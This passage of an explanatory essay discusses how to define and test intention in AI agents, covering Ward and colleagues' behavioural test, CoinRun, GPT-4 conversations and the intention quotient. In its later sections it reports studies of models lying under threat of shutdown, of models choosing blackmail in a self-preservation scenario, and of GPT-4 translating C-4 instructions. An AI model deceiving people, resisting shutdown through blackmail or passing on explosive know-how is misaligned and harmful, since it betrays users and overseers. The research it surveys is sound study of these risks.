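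Duff accepts that courts sometimes have to ask what the law should prohibit in order to decide which effects to treat as separate. During the Second World War, Mr Steane broadcast for the Germans after they threatened him and his family. A court convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy "with intent to assist the enemy", but an appeal court overturned the conviction. If assisting the enemy means making its success more likely, the assistance was a side-effect of saving his family. If it means doing what the enemy asks for its own benefit, the broadcasts themselves were assistance, and his defence should have been duress. A court using the first definition would acquit Mr Steane, but it would also have to acquit someone who made the same broadcasts for money.

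## Can an intention be inferred from behaviour?

A jury can't observe Bob's utilities, so it has to infer what he intended from what he said and did. Inferring a program's intentions can be harder, because engineers may not know what it believes, or even whether it has beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore add a second definition of intention that mentions neither beliefs nor utilities.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

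Under the subjective definition, Bob intends to get the payment if an alternative to dropping the match would be at least as good for him were the payment guaranteed. The behavioural definition replaces this calculation with an experiment, in which we guarantee the payment and see whether he changes what he does. If he puts the match away, he was going to drop it for the money. If we instead guarantee that Alice's car will burn and he still drops the match, he was not going to drop it in order to burn the car.

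Formally, a *policy oracle* Γ specifies which policy the agent follows in each version of a causal model. Let M be a model of the actual world, and let M′ be the same model after a contextual intervention fixes some outcomes, as in the subjective definition. The agent behaviourally intends those outcomes when

Γ(M′) ≠ Γ(M)

and no smaller intervention would have changed its policy.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions:

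1. Under every intervention, the agent follows a policy that maximises its expected utility.
2. The agent follows its original policy instead of the alternative only if it gets strictly more utility that way.

The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values the original policy gives them does not change how good that policy is. If the agent switches to another policy once the outcomes are fixed, the first assumption implies that the new policy is at least as good, as the subjective definition requires. Conversely, suppose that an alternative is at least as good once the outcomes are fixed. If it is better, the agent switches by the first assumption, and if the two are equally good, the agent switches by the second.

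The second assumption matters for Bob's garage because, if the garage is going to burn anyway, dropping the match and keeping it are equally good for him. He might still drop it because he sees no reason to change his plan, and the test would then miss that burning the garage was his means.

If the first assumption fails, the test can go wrong in both directions. An agent that carries on out of habit will seem not to have intended the outcome, while an easily distracted agent will seem to have intended whatever we guaranteed. The test also applies to very simple systems. If we hold a room at nineteen degrees, its thermostat leaves the heating off, so by this definition the thermostat intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits a system better the more that system behaves like a rational agent.

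There is also a practical difficulty, because we have to tell the agent about the guarantee, and this may affect its behaviour in other ways. If the insurer decides to pay whatever happens but doesn't tell Bob, he will drop the match as before.

### Coins, ambulances and bananas

Ward and colleagues first apply the test to earlier experiments with *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. The agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program finds by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent had trained with coins in many places. When the coin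 was in front of this agent, it no longer headed for the end of the level, so by the test it did intend to get the coin.

Strictly, the test requires checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible. So the coin might still have been one of several joint reasons for the first agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the example of a mouse looking for cheese to raise a more general difficulty. Even if we agree on what cheese is and roughly what an intention is, we still have to say what counts as wanting cheese. The mouse might want to eat the cheese or just to reach its location, and an experiment can separate these only if we think of them as different outcomes.

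The other demonstrations, published in 2024, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Each is a single conversation, in which Ward and colleagues counted a change in the meaning of GPT-4's answer as a change of policy. In one, a user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the test, this change means GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

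In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but not if the user had suggested an apple, which shows that mentioning a fruit was not enough to stop the hints. In a further version, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 then hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and once the user had said "monkey", it went back to hinting at "banana". We would expect this if getting the user to say "monkey" was GPT-4's means of getting them to say "banana".

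### Why the translation test misfires

Ward and colleagues also report a conversation in which their test gives the wrong result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English at a user's request. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would know how to make explosives, because it refused once that knowledge was guaranteed.

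Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, much as Chisholm's nephew did not recognise his uncle. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known what the text was, but the explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They think that on the second explanation, GPT-4 may really have intended to instruct the user. This seems to overrate the test, because if GPT-4 translated the text to be helpful, the user's knowledge of explosives could still have been a side-effect.

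Under both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that every experiment that edits a prompt has this problem. For example, changing a patient in a prompt from male to female also changes the words and statistical patterns that the model responds to, so a different answer may not be due to the patient's gender.

A control could help, as the apple did. We could add "I know nothing about C-4", which names the explosive without guaranteeing that the user can make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the mention of C-4 would probably explain both refusals. We would also need to repeat each conversation many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

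### Tests on later models

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test many times in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate a grid to a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. In another, they removed the door, which in effect guaranteed the access that the key was needed for.

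| Grid | Use of the key | Runs in which the model took it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door | opens the door | 100% |
| No door | none | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | none | 67.3% |

The drop from 100% to 17% suggests that the model usually took the key in order to open the door. In the last row, the theorem's second assumption fails. The two routes are equally good, so utility cannot explain the model's preference for the one with the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

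To look for the model's beliefs, Arghal and colleagues also trained a separate program to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified around 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, so false beliefs about the grid may explain many of the model's apparent failures to pursue the goal. However, some of these matches would occur by chance, since the model had only four possible moves. It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the program found. When the researchers altered the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

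Other researchers change the stakes for the model instead of guaranteeing an outcome. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models select an object in a guessing game and then continued the game in several parallel branches. They counted a model as deceptive if it denied its object in every branch. No model did this under neutral instructions. Under a threat of shutdown, Qwen-3-235B did it in 42% of cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 26.72%, while GPT-4o never did.

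It is harder to show that these denials were lies. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a model asked to choose a number secretly may not have chosen one until someone asks what it is. If the model never writes a choice down, a later denial need not contradict anything it had decided. Shkolnikov also imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, but it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

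Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report. A model that has made an illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that has made no such trade gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. If a model favours the false report only when it would benefit, this is evidence that the benefit of misleading people affects its preference. His experiments on two families of models found deceptive-looking behaviour without such a mechanism, but also cases where what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for deceiving.

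He adds that even a model that passes this test may have got its strategy from its prompt or its training. That matters less for whether the deception was intended than for where it came from. Soldiers who follow orders act intentionally, even though the plan is someone else's.

Asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable way to learn its intention. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined the written reasoning of four models in a scenario where they could blackmail someone. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while sentences that formed a plan had more. So a model can state a reason that isn't the one it acts on, as Davidson's poisoner might. But the result doesn't show that self-preservation played no part, because a motive could affect the decision without appearing in the text.

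Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to score systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and to average the scores. They have not yet tested this on real systems. The average would measure how much a system behaves like an intentional agent, but not which outcomes it intends. Bob would score the same whether he burned the garage for the money or for a vegetable plot.

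### Scoring how far an agent favours an outcome

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure that doesn't require telling the agent anything. Given a model of the environment, they calculate the probability P that the agent's policy leads to an outcome, along with the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted policy could achieve. The *intention quotient* is

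(P − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The quotient is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring the outcome about and 0 if it does as little as possible. The denominator is the *scope of agency*, which measures how much difference the agent could have made. The score for a series of moments is an average of their quotients, with more weight given to moments with more agency.

Suppose lightning gives the garage a 10% chance of burning down even if Bob keeps the match. He could raise the chance to 90% by throwing the match into the loft, but he drops it where he stands, which raises it to 70%. Once the fire has caught, he could fan it, but he leaves it alone.

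| Moment | Lowest | Bob's policy | Highest | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before he drops the match | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| After the fire has caught | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 |

The weighted average is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require at least 0.75 for evidence of intentional behaviour and at most 0.25 for evidence against it, along with an average agency of at least 0.5. By these standards, the evidence about Bob is inconclusive, although he plainly intends to burn the garage. The measure gives too low a score to people who want an outcome but don't do everything they can to bring it about, perhaps because they also have another aim, such as staying out of the loft.

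It also fails to separate means from side-effects. Suppose Alice's car burns in 98% of garage fires and never otherwise. At the first moment, the three probabilities for the car are 0.098, 0.686 and 0.882, and the quotient is again 0.75. Now suppose Bob can also start the fire at the front, which would spare the car. If he does, the quotient for the car falls to about 0. But if he starts it at the back because that is nearer, the quotient stays high even though he isn't aiming at the car.

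Cano Córdoba and colleagues use variations of this kind when the original events are inconclusive. In their simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18 because the driver could do little to affect the outcome. They then varied the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. Cano Córdoba explains how he designed the three drivers they compared in his later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*.

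| Driver | Scenarios examined | Quotient | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if possible | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | inconclusive |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The results match the designs, but a fuller validation would compare the scores with human judgements, as the thesis notes. The thesis also describes a case where the score suggests an intention that the agent lacks. A car misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 and accelerates. It appears to speed intentionally in slow areas, though it is trying to obey the limit. The thesis argues that, for other road users, this systematic fault is functionally equivalent to intentional speeding. That may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but the car still doesn't intend to speed, because it believes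 it is keeping to the limit.

### Agents without a model of the world

Some programs may have no beliefs of this kind. A *model-free* reinforcement learning agent learns which action to take in each situation without learning to predict what its actions will cause. After training, it looks up an action. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such an agent can still have intentions.

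Ashton and Franklin start from Duff's account, on which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. If training rewards an agent for a result, we could say that the agent wants that result. Training also makes an action more frequent if it leads to the result more often than the alternatives do. The agent therefore acts as it does because the action tended to produce the result, and they suggest that this could satisfy the two conditions about belief.

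They compare such agents to people acting quickly and out of habit, whom philosophers often count as acting intentionally. The law doesn't require careful planning for an act to be intentional either. Someone who kills after losing control under provocation may have a partial excuse, but the law doesn't treat them like someone who kills while asleep.

Ashton and Franklin themselves wonder whether they are "stretching belief too far", since the agent has no idea what its actions will lead to. The comparison with habit supports this doubt. A woman who locks her door without thinking still has a belief about how the lock works. If we tell her that her new lock turns the other way, she can adjust at once. A model-free agent would typically need more trial and error. Its past successes explain why it acts, but they do not give it a belief about means that could change separately from its habits.

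Ashton and Franklin turn instead to Duff's test of whether the action would have failed without the result. Many of these agents estimate the reward they can expect from each situation, and Ashton and Franklin suggest treating a situation with a low estimate as a failure. But the estimate may not distinguish an end from something that usually accompanies it. If every garage fire in training also burned a car, the agent could learn to expect less reward whenever it saw an undamaged car. The test would then imply that the agent intended to burn the car.

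They conclude that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only if we consider it together with the environment it trained in. This lets us explain what its behaviour is for, but it puts the knowledge of means in the agent's history instead of in the agent.

However, "model-free" describes how an agent learns, and a model-free agent might still acquire a model of the world. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implying that an agent whose choices remain nearly optimal under interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The *CoinRun* agent that had seen coins in many places may only have learned to react to them. We would have better reason to say that an agent believed its action was a means of reaching the coin if it also chose well, without further training, when we changed which actions led there.
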